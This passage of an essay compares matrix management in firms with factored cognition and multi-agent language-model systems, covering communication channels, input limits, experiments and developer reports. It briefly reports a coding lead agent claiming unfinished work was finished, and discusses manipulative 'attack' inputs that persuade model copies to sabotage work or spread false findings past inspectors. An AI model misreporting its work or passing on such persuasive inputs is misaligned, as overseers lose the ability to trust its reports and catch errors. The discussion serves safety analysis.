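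Peters's choice of positive examples creates a similar problem. He interviewed executives at half a dozen consistently successful companies that seemed free of the troubles that had driven others to the matrix. He included no unsuccessful companies without a matrix, so his sample can't show that avoiding one helps. *Matrix Management*, from Global Integration, the training firm Bland works for, points out that several companies Peters held up as alternatives, including IBM, Procter & Gamble and General Motors, later adopted some form of matrix. But "some form of matrix" could describe almost any large company. Peters cites a survey of 70 companies that found 18 kinds of divisional structure, some of them more jumbled than a typical matrix.

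Case reports also rarely include evidence of how the company would have fared without a matrix. The managers in Peters's first example were quarrelling about Livorno before they had a matrix, and might have gone on quarrelling without one. These reports are still good evidence that a fault can occur and of how it arises, but not of how often it occurs.

### Rivalry and divided authority

Some of the reported faults arise only when people want different things. Others would arise even if the two superiors were selfless and equally able, because each would still see only part of the problem, as the two administrators in Milwaukee did. The case reports don't make this distinction, but a reader can make it by asking how much of each fault would remain if both superiors wanted the same result.

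| Reported fault | What rivalry contributes | What dual authority causes by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Power struggles | Managers compete for status, staff and money | Two superiors give instructions that can't both be followed |
| Blurred responsibility | Managers blame each other | It is unclear whose instruction led to the result |
| Slow decisions | Managers withhold consent to gain something in return | Each decision waits for two people, and disagreements go up to a third |
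| Too many meetings | Managers gather analysis to use against each other | Both superiors have to learn what the other knows |
| Weak compromises | Managers give way to keep the peace | Half of one plan and half of another may not fit together |

Decisions in a matrix can be slow even without rivalry between managers. Suppose a busy manager has an even chance of answering a request on any given day. An engineer with one boss waits two days on average. An engineer who needs approval from two such bosses waits about two and two-thirds days, a third longer, even if they always agree.

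Accounts of hospitals describe both problems that a matrix creates without any rivalry and problems that rivalry makes worse. A person interviewed for *Redesigning value-based hospital structures*, a study of Dutch hospitals, expected a matrix to require a lot of coordination wherever the two lines of management cross, and thought this might be reason enough to switch to one line or the other. *Organizing integrated care in a university hospital*, about a Danish hospital, warns of confusion and conflicts over leadership, and adds that hospitals are especially prone to them because professions often dispute the boundaries between their work.

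*Matrix management of projects and power struggles* (1994) starts from the hypothesis that dividing power among managers creates conflict over what people ought to do, and that the way they then behave threatens the division of power. The paper applies this hypothesis to a research laboratory. The hypothesis would explain why a balanced matrix is hard to keep balanced even if nobody set out to dominate.

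The faults in the middle column should matter much less for a worker whose two parents are copies of one language model. The faults in the last column could still occur, although a complete record of each worker's instructions would make it easier to trace whose instruction produced a result. A rule that one superior always prevails would remove most of the waiting, but it would also reduce the other superior to an adviser, and the organization would then have an integrating role instead of a matrix.

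## Communication in designs for factored cognition

An employee with two bosses can talk to both of them. In the plain tree from the multiplication example, a worker can only ask sub-questions and send one reply, so a second parent or a liaison could not reach it. Ought's taxonomy describes several more channels. Most serve other purposes, such as handling long documents or correcting mistakes, but some also let information cross between branches.

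### Channels between workers

The basic channel is the sub-question, which comes with a budget of calls. A finding in one branch can reach another through this channel only if every worker on the path up to their common ancestor and back down reads it and passes it on.

The text of a sub-question also has to contain everything the next worker needs. Workers couldn't sort a list of a million items this way, because the list wouldn't fit on the first worker's page. Ought solves this with pointers. If the first worker puts square brackets around 300 and 5019, the second sees only "What is #1 * #2?" She can open #2 and find 5019, or leave it closed and ask another worker whether #2 equals 1. Pointers can also divide up a book, with each one containing a sentence and another pointer to the rest.

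In theory, sub-questions and pointers are enough for any computation. Each worker could carry out one step of a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time. But this doesn't show that workers can find the right steps for a question such as how to invest $100,000 to do the most good.

Pointers also let a worker pass on information without reading it. In the bathtub example, the parent asks for a list of five ways to approach the problem, gets back a pointer to the list, and can pass that pointer to a worker in another branch without opening it. In the pump factory, this would be like the general manager forwarding a sealed envelope from the machinist to the designer. Forwarding it takes almost none of her attention, but because she hasn't read the message, she can't notice that a second pump uses the same bracket.

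Under plain recursion, a worker's job ends with its reply. The variant called strong HCH also allows follow-up messages. In Ought's example, a worker who has given the size of an American football field is then asked "What about a soccer field?" The question makes sense only because the worker's page still shows the earlier exchange. Each message produces a new version of the worker and leaves the old one unchanged, so a parent can return to an earlier version and ask it something else. Nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind, so with human workers a different person takes over the page each time.

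A message can also contain a pointer to a worker. For example, a parent can ask one worker to let two others debate a question and report their arguments. The two debaters may come from different branches, so this is the closest the taxonomy comes to putting two departments in touch.

It still differs from a telephone call, because old versions don't change. Suppose the machinist and the designer are workers, and the machinist has a pointer to the designer. When he asks about the cracked bracket, the version of the designer that answers him learns about the crack. But the designer's parent still has a pointer to the earlier version, which doesn't know about the crack and would draw the same tight bend again. The parent finds out only if somebody gives it the new version or tells it the result.

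Another design keeps every workspace open after its first reply. A question such as how many cars there are in the US starts with the answer "I don't know", and a series of workers each improve it slightly. If a worker changes a reply, the system copies the change to the parent's page and marks that page as stale, meaning another worker has to look at it again. Rewording a sub-question makes the child's page stale in the same way. A correction can therefore reach any branch, but it moves one page at a time and stops wherever a worker sees no reason to change anything.

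Since each worker sees only one page, a program has to choose which page comes next. Ought suggests that going through all the pages repeatedly may be good enough in theory. It could be slow in practice. In a tree of 1,000 pages, a correction that has to go up three levels and down three could take six full rounds, or 6,000 calls, if the order is unlucky.

The last channel, reflection, gives a worker a pointer to a record of the computation. The worker can ask helpers which steps used the budget, or whether any step searched through more than a million possibilities. If the record includes the worker's ancestors, reflection can also replace some messages to the parent. A worker who doesn't know which unit to use can have a helper look at the context and answer "square metres". The worker with the dime could find out the same way whether "fill" means loose dimes, provided some ancestor's page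 makes that clear. Since the parent's page lists the siblings' questions and answers, the worker can learn about other branches too.

Reflection has the widest reach of these channels, but it may be hard to use. Ought points out that workers would have to understand a huge computation in small pieces, which is the kind of task they were already struggling with.

| Channel | How information gets from one branch to another | Who reads it on the way |
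|---|---|---|
| Sub-questions and replies | Up to the common ancestor and down again | Every worker on the path |
| Pointers to data | The same path | Nobody has to |
| Follow-up messages | The same path, but parents can go back and ask for more | Every worker on the path |
| Pointers to workers | Directly, once a worker has the pointer | Only the two workers in contact |
| Persistent workspaces | One page at a time through the tree | Whoever updates each stale page |
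| Reflection that includes ancestors | From the record of the tree | Only the worker who looks and its helpers |

### Hidden side effects

None of these channels lets a worker secretly change what a distant worker sees. Ought borrows this restriction from functional programming, where a procedure affects the rest of the program only through the value it returns. The restriction makes a worker's duty easy to state: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." That duty becomes less clear if a worker can change things elsewhere without going through its parent.

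Suppose all workers share a page of useful facts, which lists the volume of a dime as 0.34 cubic centimetres. A worker on the bathtub question realizes that loose dimes leave about a third of the space empty, so each one takes up about 0.51 cubic centimetres. He changes the figure on the shared page. This helps his parent, but a worker in another branch is using the same figure to work out how much metal a million dimes contain, and her answer comes out 50 per cent too high. To avoid this, the first worker would have to think about everybody who might read the page, and neither he nor his parent knows who they are.

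Some things have to change, such as a conversation with a user, where each message affects what it makes sense to write next. If several workers wrote to the same user, they would interfere with each other. Ought proposes a pointer that nobody can copy. A worker who passes it on loses access, and sending a message uses it up and returns a new one, so only one worker can write to the user at a time. The same rule could apply to a shared document, although workers in other branches would have to wait their turn.

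### Small inputs as a safety measure

Limiting what a worker reads saves attention, but it also has a safety purpose, which Christiano explains in *Universality and security amplification*. He imagines many copies of himself working together, all honest and trying to help. One copy may occasionally misbehave by chance, but the others can probably outvote it, because two copies are unlikely to go wrong at the same time. However, a clever argument might persuade a copy to sabotage the work, and it would persuade ten copies just as easily, so adding more copies doesn't help. Christiano calls such an input an attack.

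His solution is to break questions into pieces too simple to contain an attack. He measures how complex a question Q is by how rarely it would come up:

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Here µ(Q) is the probability of getting Q from a random process that generates questions, often by taking a larger question and picking one of its sub-questions. A sub-question such as "when did this happen?" can come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu, so it is more common than either of those questions, and therefore simpler. If each question has 16 sub-questions, this argument works as long as nobody who sees a sub-question could guess the original with probability above 1/32.

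This conflicts with the purpose of many lateral relations. The worker with the dime would give a better answer if it knew about the bathtub. But a sub-question that mentions the bathtub reveals its own purpose, so it may be no simpler than the original question.

Christiano also estimates how simple the pieces need to be. A person who writes a test question every 30 seconds, full time, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He thinks people who deliberately look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. A small team could therefore do the equivalent of checking 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He feels fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions contain no attack and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and he doesn't know where in between attacks would start.

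If all messages were equally likely, 10⁸ messages would cover only the two-word messages from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Common questions can be much longer, so the risk depends on how unusual a message is rather than on its length. A liaison who fills in a standard form therefore adds less risk than one who writes freely.

These numbers are guesses about a careful person who knows about the danger, and Christiano expects someone to find a better definition of complexity. Each language model would need its own tests. Small inputs also make the system less capable. For example, no worker is allowed to see a whole French sentence, so translations get worse, and after enough splitting the system may only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. *Universality and security amplification* accepts this loss on the assumption that the system can still learn to use outside experts safely.

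### Four tests for a new channel

Neither Ought nor Christiano provides a checklist for adding channels, but four tests follow from their reasons for restricting them:

1. Everything a worker reads for its piece stays under a fixed limit.
2. The system records everything that influences the worker during the task.
3. A person or model that sees only this record can judge whether the worker's output was a good response to it.
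4. The worker always knows whose request it is answering.

For the input test, a pointer should count only when the worker opens it, and then the full length of the material it points to should count. Follow-up messages have to count together with the earlier exchanges on the page, because otherwise a worker could read an entire book through a long series of short messages. If the limit is 1,000 words and each exchange takes 100, the page is full after ten exchanges, and a parent who wants to continue has to start a new page with a summary.

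The record has to include overwritten text, because a worker may have relied on a figure that somebody later replaced. It should also show when the system reused an answer. To save calls, a system can store each reply and return it whenever another worker asks the same question, so two branches may seem to confirm each other when both got their answer from a single call. A language model's training influences every answer and no record can fully capture it, so the test covers only what reaches the worker during the task.

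An inspector may not be able to judge a worker's reasoning even from a complete record. In a plain tree, an inspector can take the answers to the worker's sub-questions as given and check only whether the worker used them sensibly, while other inspectors check the answers themselves. But if the worker relied on a general impression of 50 other branches, an inspector may be unable to tell whether that impression was fair, even if every word was recorded.

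A worker can help other branches and still pass the fourth test. When the machinist asks the designer a question in strong HCH, one version of the designer answers for the machinist while the version that the parent kept still works for the parent. Problems arise when the same version receives conflicting requests, as can happen in a matrix. A worker with two parents passes the test only if it has a rule for whose request comes first. The shared page of facts fails the test even if the system logs every change, because a worker who edits it has no particular reader to serve.

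### Whether lessons from firms transfer

Some critics of factored cognition think firms already show how badly people split up problems. Firms could make a lot of money by doing it well, yet departments still misunderstand each other and solve the wrong problem, even though most employees honestly try to help. These critics think the main difficulty is finding pieces that people can work on separately, and that good ways to divide a problem are rare. For example, the best cure for a vibrating pump may be a different motor, but a designer whose piece of the problem includes only the casing will miss it.

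Defenders reply that a tree of copies isn't much like a firm, since copies have no careers or departments to protect. Many economic theories of the firm attribute inefficiency to people's conflicting interests, and would predict far less of it if everyone wanted the same thing. Copies also cost little to run, so a tree could use most of its calls for checking. Developers can train one model in an elaborate procedure and have every copy follow it, while a firm has to train each employee.

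But shared goals don't remove every problem of coordination. A parent who divides 100 calls among five sub-questions has to guess which are hard, and the children can't tell how much their answers matter to the others. In a market, prices carry some of this information, and would be useful even if every buyer and seller were selfless. Checking also has limits, because a worker who can't tell a good metallurgist from a bad one may be no better at choosing somebody to judge metallurgists.

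The critics also argue that even when workers don't compete with each other, messages that persuade workers to repeat them will spread, whether or not they are true and whatever the workers intend. Suppose a worker deep in the tree ignores its question and replies that whoever asked the top question urgently needs to know something else. If the worker's parent finds this convincing, the parent passes the warning on, and the next parent may do the same.

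A deep tree can filter out errors or concentrate them, because even a small difference in how likely parents are to pass on false and sound findings can compound across levels. Suppose 1 per cent of the findings at the bottom are false but alarming, and parents are twice as likely to pass these on as sound ones. Each level then doubles the odds that a surviving finding is false. The odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 64 to 99 after six levels, so about 39 per cent of the findings that reach the top are false. If careful checking instead makes parents half as likely to pass on a false finding as a sound one, the share falls to about 0.02 per cent.

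*Universality and security amplification* acknowledges this danger. Christiano notes that a group selects among the patterns of behaviour that spread through it, and that some of these could become harmful even if every member means well. He expects methods for making individuals safer can also work on groups, but he finds the problem confusing and says researchers lack the tools to analyze it.

Using copies weakens the defenders' case here. Copies have no rivalries, but they share blind spots. A false finding that convinces one parent will probably convince the next, and the copies assigned to check it may believe it too. In a firm, a rival department at least has a reason to look for the mistake. Checks that take little effort help most when the checkers see different evidence or ask a different question, such as how the finding could be wrong.

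Galbraith's theory depends mostly on the difficulties that arise when each person sees only part of a problem, and these occur even without rivalry. A pump's bracket can crack although the machinist and the designer both want the pump to work, because each lacks information the other has. Experiments in which cooperative people each handle one piece of a problem can help show how much difficulty remains without rivalry, since the participants don't have competing departmental interests.

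## Experiments with separate workers and with added communication

In autumn 2018, Ought invited programmers to solve puzzles in relay. Each person worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then left the code and a page of notes for the next person. More recent experiments use language models, which researchers can run many times with and without a communication channel between workers.

### People with one piece each

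In the relay, 98 people made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that need a computer program to solve. They spent about 47 hours in total and solved four puzzles.

This sounds worse than it is, because each puzzle got an average of seven attempts, or about 70 minutes in total, and one of these programmers working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. Fifteen of the puzzles got fewer than five attempts. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles under any arrangement, and Ought ran no rigorous comparison with people working alone.

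Some of the trouble did come from missing context. One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and spending a few turns entirely on reading. In the longest relay, 41 people worked on the same puzzle, and one wrong line of code survived to the end because it was hard to find in ten minutes. Being able to question earlier players would probably have helped with the documents, since the people who wrote them knew which parts mattered. It would probably have helped less with the bug, because whoever wrote the faulty line presumably thought it was right.

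Players did better when a predecessor left a test for a finished part, or a next step they could take without understanding the whole puzzle. For example, one puzzle needed a fast check for whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes.

Ought also tried the tree arrangement, using software called Mosaic. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, usually with 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when they split it up, so they finished only a few. Ought suspected that the time pressure made the work harder than necessary, and came to prefer limiting how much text each workspace could take in and send out, for instance to 400 characters.

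The participants also discussed strategy in a group chat, so even this strict tree had an informal lateral channel beside it. They needed shared norms about, for example, whether to use up a time budget or return the time they couldn't use well. Ought treated the sessions as practice in running experiments and drew almost no conclusion about whether factored cognition works.

Ought (2020) later tested whether isolated people could check an argument. It built short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, and showed each participant a single step without the review or the other steps. When there were no levels of argument below the main claim (trees of depth 0), participants' judgments separated true claims from false ones no better than chance. With one or two levels of argument, the judgments beat chance across a range of settings. But participants disagreed so much about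 single steps that the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their answers.

Everyone who judged a given step lacked the same context, so differences in how much of the argument they had seen can't explain the disagreement. They may have applied different standards or guessed differently at what the missing text said. For example, if a step quotes a reviewer who calls a film "unforgettable", a judge who can't see the next sentence has to guess whether this is praise. A sibling with the review could tell the judge in one exchange.

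Mistakes about single steps also add up. If judges wrongly reject a sound step 10 per cent of the time, a sound argument with five steps will fail at least one check 41 per cent of the time.

### What splitting costs and what messages can achieve

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, worked out mathematically when language models gain from exchanging messages. They divide an input of length N equally among w models, all of which see the question. They count the messages and the depth, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Depth roughly determines how long the group takes.

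Recall, such as finding one entry in a long list, requires the least coordination. Only one agent has the entry, and it reports what it found. Neither the depth nor the number of messages grows with the length of the list.

Messages save the most time when agents can work on their shares separately and then combine the results. For example, to find out whether a string of digits contains an even number of 1s, each agent counts the 1s in its own share, and the agents then merge their answers in pairs. With N digits and w agents, the depth is on the order of N/w + log w, and the number of messages is on the order of w. Ignoring constant factors, 32 agents with 1,024 digits need a depth of about 37 and send about 32 messages, while one agent would need a depth of 1,024.

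Adding agents doesn't speed up questions like "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" One agent may know that George's friend is Mary, and another that Mary's boss is Paula, but the second can't look anything up until the first has answered. A question with k such hops needs on the order of k messages and k rounds however many agents take part, and extra agents only let the group hold more facts.

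The cracked bracket was a problem of this kind. The machinist knew where the crack was, the designer knew the bend, and somebody had to combine what they knew before anyone could look for a remedy. In a tree of workers, each message between branches also has to go up to a common ancestor and back down, whereas workers in this model can message each other directly.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Meta's Llama models, comparing agents that exchanged messages in a preset order with a vote among copies that each read the whole text. Voting did worse as texts grew longer, while the performance of agents with separate shares of the text stayed steady. Communication also did better than voting on counting and usually on questions with several hops. Voting sometimes did better on questions with only four hops, and the researchers suspect this is because each extra round of communication added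 another chance of failure.

This is a best case for factored cognition because every agent knows the full question, unlike the worker with the dime, who didn't know about the bathtub. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also warn that in many practical systems a single manager collects all the answers, so the overload moves to the manager. Their remedy is to add layers that summarize answers on the way up, which in Galbraith's terms is a taller hierarchy.

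Dividing a problem also needs to be compared with giving all of it to one agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, point out that teams often look better only because they use more computation. They measured computation in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and gave one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested four models on two collections of questions whose answers each depend on several facts. The table gives average accuracy for the single agent and three of the teams.

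| Arrangement | 100 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Planner sets steps for workers in sequence | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Planner sets separate sub-tasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Two agents debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |

The teams did better than the single agent at 100 tokens, but that limit left hardly any room for reasoning. The single agent did best at 1,000 tokens, and at 10,000 the debate scored almost as well. The two arrangements in which a planner splits the question are the closest to factored cognition, and they scored roughly three to five points below the single agent at both of these higher limits.

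Tran and Kiela explain the gap with a result from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that members of a team write from C. The messages can't hold more information about the answer than the material they came from:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

For example, a parent who gets only the number 0.34 can't recover the worker's doubt about the gaps between dimes.

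The argument assumes that one agent can make full use of everything it reads. Tran and Kiela tested what happens when it can't by replacing part of the text with random words. The single agent did better when they replaced 30 per cent of the text, but the sequential team did clearly better at 70 per cent. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the team did not overtake the single agent.

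One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 124 questions correctly as a single agent but incorrectly as a sequential team. In 23 of these cases, the team wrote the right answer in its reasoning but left it out of the final reply. The single agent made the same mistake in 9 of the 72 cases where only the team was right, so dividing the work isn't the only cause of these omissions.

Kim and colleagues (2025) compared independent, centralized, peer-to-peer and mixed teams in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. According to Tran and Kiela's summary, when computation was equal, teams helped mostly with weaker models or harder tasks, and the benefit shrank or reversed as the underlying model improved. Perhaps this is because a strong model can already do most of the work alone, while coordination still uses tokens.

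These results show how much is lost by splitting a problem that one agent could have read in full. Factored cognition may still be worth that loss, because an agent that reads everything isn't bounded. The comparison also left out tasks that need tools. The loss may be unavoidable for a tree when the material doesn't fit into one context window.

### Asking one peer and telling everyone

*Ask on Demand* (2026) gives agents that otherwise work separately something close to Galbraith's direct contact. Three copies of a model attempt the same task, each in its own copy of a simulated environment. When an agent lacks information, it can write a request stating what it needs, what it already has and what decision depends on the answer.

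A much smaller model, the gate, then approves or rejects the request. If the gate approves it, a program searches the other agents' completed records and picks the agent whose records contain the best-matching passage. A separate model call writes an answer from those records and attaches exact excerpts. That agent carries on with its own work, so this version of direct contact avoids the usual interruption. In the pump factory, the engineer had to stop drawing to hear the machinist's question.

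The researchers trained the gate by replaying each moment twice, once with the request approved and once with it denied, and running the whole team to the end each time. They repeated this five to twenty times per request. The gate learned to approve requests that raised the team's final score, or that left it unchanged and saved tokens. In use, its only inputs are the request and the information the requesting agent has.

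The main test used 120 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate several everyday apps. The table shows the results for the larger of two models, with token use relative to agents that never communicate.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 53.9% | 1.00 |
| Every request granted | 56.7% | 1.13 |
| Gate decides, random peer answers | 58.3% | 1.13 |
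| Gate decides, best-matching peer answers | 62.8% | 1.09 |

Granting every request gained only 2.8 of the full system's 8.9 points, and the rest depended on turning some requests down. Choosing the right peer also mattered, which fits the earlier point that direct contact works only if people know whom to call. When agents instead shared their findings at regular intervals, whether or not anyone had asked, they completed 54.7 per cent of tasks, hardly more than with no communication.

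On 200 online shopping tasks, the full system raised the success rate from 42.5 to 45.5 per cent and used 8 per cent fewer tokens, probably because agents repeated less of each other's work. A smaller model completed 31.1 per cent of the AppWorld tasks with the system and 27.5 per cent without it. In teams of nine, the larger model again did better on AppWorld with the system, but made slightly fewer successful purchases.

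The size of the main gain is uncertain because the researchers ran each arrangement three times, and the completion rate without communication had a standard deviation of 5.4 points between runs. A more basic limit is that all three agents attempt the same task. The results show that one agent can benefit from what another has already tried, but they give little evidence about workers whose pieces have to fit together.

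Broadcasting did much worse in another experiment. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave agents 24 hours to build machine-learning programs for problems from MLE-bench, a collection of past competitions with human leaderboards. They compared one agent in a single long session with an agent encouraged to delegate to helpers, three agents working side by side, and three agents that could also send messages to all their peers. Every arrangement had the same model, time limit and machine, but not the same number of tokens.

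| Arrangement | Average leaderboard percentile | Medal-level results (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5 | 55.7% (48.2 to 62.9) |
| One agent that can delegate | 63.6 | 45.2% (38.1 to 54.8) |
| Three silent agents | 67.8 | 52.4% (42.8 to 61.9) |
| Three agents that broadcast | 58.9 | 33.3% (23.8 to 40.5) |

The first three intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that delegation hurts or that silent parallel runs help. But the interval for broadcasting lies entirely below the one for silent agents, so the messages seem to have hurt performance.

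Much of the loss from broadcasting occurred when teams chose which program to submit. Agents didn't know their true scores, so each team's entry was the program that scored best in its agents' own checks. If each team had submitted its best program, the broadcasting agents would have reached the 68.6th percentile and the silent ones the 71.8th, a gap of about three points. With the teams' own choices, the gap was nearly nine. A message may have spread a misleading way of checking, so a bad program looked good to every agent. Brilliantov and colleagues don't establish the cause, and they used only 14 problems for this comparison.

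The two experiments use different models and tasks, so comparing their results can't establish that asking works better than broadcasting. *Ask on Demand* provides better evidence because it compares regular sharing with answering on request on the same tasks. In both experiments, though, more messages could make results worse or barely improve them. The network model of Dodds and colleagues can't reproduce this because its messages never mislead the people who read them.

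### The power to send work back

In Galbraith's theory, integrators rely on persuasion at first and gain formal power as tasks become more uncertain. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested a related change in a team of language models. The team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, and it produced business reports about laptops from product details and customer reviews. All five could read a shared page of earlier work.

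In the flat team, the manager passed work along and could comment on it. In the hierarchical team, the manager could also reject work and order a revision, up to twice per report. Both teams used the same models in the same roles, and each wrote one report on each of the 43 laptops. Five language models then scored the 86 reports from 1 to 5.

Flat teams scored 4.72 for usefulness, against 4.62 for hierarchical ones. The gap was small on the scale but fairly consistent, with an effect size (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences) of 0.42. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time. Flat teams also scored higher for clarity, with an effect size of 0.34, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out any one of three judges. The hierarchical teams used 51.5 per cent more tokens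 and took a third longer.

The drafts show that the difference arose during revision. The hierarchical teams' first drafts had about the same length, vocabulary and number of hedging words, such as "may" and "could", as the flat teams' reports. When told to revise, the writer usually kept nearly all of its text and added qualifications. The hierarchical teams' final reports contained 5.0 hedging words per thousand words, compared with 3.3 in the flat teams' reports. In the 11 cases where the manager never used its power, the reports were no worse than those of the flat teams.

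Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should have the power to demand corrections only when it can verify something. Their experiment supports withholding the power in other cases. It could not properly test whether the power helps when the manager can verify something, because both teams got almost every product detail right and left the manager practically nothing to correct. As evidence that it does help, they cite work by others, including OrgAgent, a layered system that did better than flat teams on questions with short answers. An experiment with planted errors would test the advice more directly.

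Hedging may make a claim more honest, and counting hedging words can't distinguish honest doubt from padding. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which was which. They preferred the flat team's version about half the time (21 of 39) and often disagreed with each other.

The two teams differed in how much their managers read as well as in authority. The hierarchical manager reviewed the entire shared page after every step, while the flat manager looked only at the latest piece. Some of the extra revisions may have come from this additional reading, and some of the extra tokens surely did. Galbraith gives integrators power because departments insist on different things, and the experiment leaves out this conflict. Ellen Fisher needed a budget because manufacturing could refuse her, but the writer in this team never refused anyone.

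### Interdependence and checking

In most of these experiments, the pieces of work depended on each other far less than they do in a pump factory. In AppWorld and MLE-bench, each agent could finish the whole task alone. The report writers depended on the researcher and the analyst, but in the flat team the researcher never had to change anything in response to the writer's work.

In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) describe these differences with terms from the organization theorist James Thompson. Work is pooled if people contribute separately to a common result, and sequential if one person's output is the next person's input. It is reciprocal if each person's output affects the other's, so both have to keep adjusting. The bracket and the press are reciprocal, because the designer has to change the bracket if the factory has no press strong enough to bend it.

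Barres and colleagues think AI benchmarks mostly leave out such conditions. They had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the papers for 522 prominent benchmarks and look for six features of work in organizations, including interdependence, divided information and divided authority. Only 118 papers, or 23 per cent, claimed that their benchmark included any of the six, and about half of those claimed just one. Interdependence was less common than divided information. The share of papers claiming at least one feature is rising, and reached 33 per cent for benchmarks from 2026.

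These counts rely on papers' descriptions of their benchmarks, so they may miss interdependence that the descriptions leave out. Two of the four researchers also work at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with data for training and testing and has a commercial interest in demand for new benchmarks. Still, the gap fits the experiments above, and it limits what they can show about Galbraith's theory. He would expect lateral relations to waste effort where pieces barely depend on each other, so the poor results for broadcasting don't contradict him. The gains in *Ask on Demand* don't confirm his theory either, since they came from sharing discoveries about one task.

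The experiments with language models also provide little evidence about inspection, because they measure whether the final result is good, not how well an overseer could have caught a bad one from the record. Ought's argument test came closest, because participants had to judge steps they hadn't written, and they disagreed a lot about those steps. *Ask on Demand* attaches excerpts to its answers, which should make checking easier, but the main results don't include a test of whether an overseer finds more mistakes with the excerpts.

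A more useful experiment would give workers different pieces that constrain each other, such as the bracket and the press. Researchers would let sibling workers ask each other questions in some runs but not in others, keep the total number of tokens equal across runs, and plant some false information. They would score the answers, and also give inspectors a fixed amount of time with the records and count the errors the inspectors find.

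Accuracy could then improve while safety gets worse. Suppose questions between siblings reduce wrong answers from 20 to 12 per cent, but also make the records harder to follow, so that inspectors catch half of the wrong answers instead of three quarters. Undetected wrong answers would rise from 5 to 6 per cent of all answers.

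## Developers' reports from multi-agent systems in use

In software, an agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as web search or a code editor, until it judges that it has finished. Since 2025, several companies that put many agents on one task have described what went wrong and what they changed. These cases are closer to the pump factory than most of the experiments were, because agents writing the same program affect each other's work. But the companies sell the systems they describe, and they usually changed several things at once without a control group. They were trying to improve speed and output, and none of them measured how well an overseer could use the record to catch a wrong result.

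### Subagents that only report back

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research tool built by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A lead agent plans a search and divides it among subagents, which work in parallel and report back. The subagents can't coordinate with each other, and the lead agent can't redirect them once they have started. The lead agent waits for the whole batch to finish, so one slow search can hold up the whole system.

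In early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system, agents distracted each other with too many updates and repeated each other's work. Given a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic then had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries, rather than letting the subagents compare notes. It also wrote rules for how many agents to use, from one for a simple fact to more than ten for complex research. In Galbraith's terms, these are rules, targets and more self-contained tasks.

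In Anthropic's own test, a lead agent with subagents scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single agent. The lead agent and subagents probably used far more computation, since Anthropic's multi-agent systems typically use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat and its single agents about four times as many. Anthropic says that such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens. In Tran and Kiela's controlled comparison, much of this kind of advantage disappeared when single-agent and multi-agent systems had the same token limit.

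Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for this design because the parts depend on each other too much. A day earlier, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had argued more broadly against dividing work among agents. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines two subagents building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. Even if both have read the full request, they may choose different visual styles, leaving a third agent to combine pieces that don't match.

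Yan's explanation is that every action contains unstated decisions. An instruction can't settle them in advance, because whoever writes it doesn't know they will come up. Two engineers whose code conflicts would talk it over, which Galbraith calls direct contact, but Yan thought the agents of 2025 couldn't do this reliably enough. He recommended a single agent that makes all the decisions in sequence. For long tasks, another model would compress the history to fit in the context window. He still preferred single agents in September 2025, according to jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025).

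### From equal peers to a tree

Cursor, which makes a code editor, began with lateral relations and then removed most of them. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026 that the company first gave its agents equal status and a shared file, an arrangement that resembles a team without a leader. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time, to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

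Cursor's agents kept the lock too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because most were waiting. Cursor then dropped the lock and rejected an agent's change only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but agents still chose small, safe changes, and nobody took on the difficult parts. The agents seem to have needed a leader so that somebody was responsible for the whole task, whereas Galbraith's teams need one to settle deadlocks.

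The next versions had a lead agent that handed out work. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes one in which this agent had to plan, explore the code, assign tasks, check on workers, review and merge their changes, and decide when to stop. It began to pause at random, do the work itself and report that it had finished when it hadn't. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs. This is a plausible case of an overloaded superior. Cursor responded by adding levels, so that a planner can hand part of its task to a subplanner, which can do the same.

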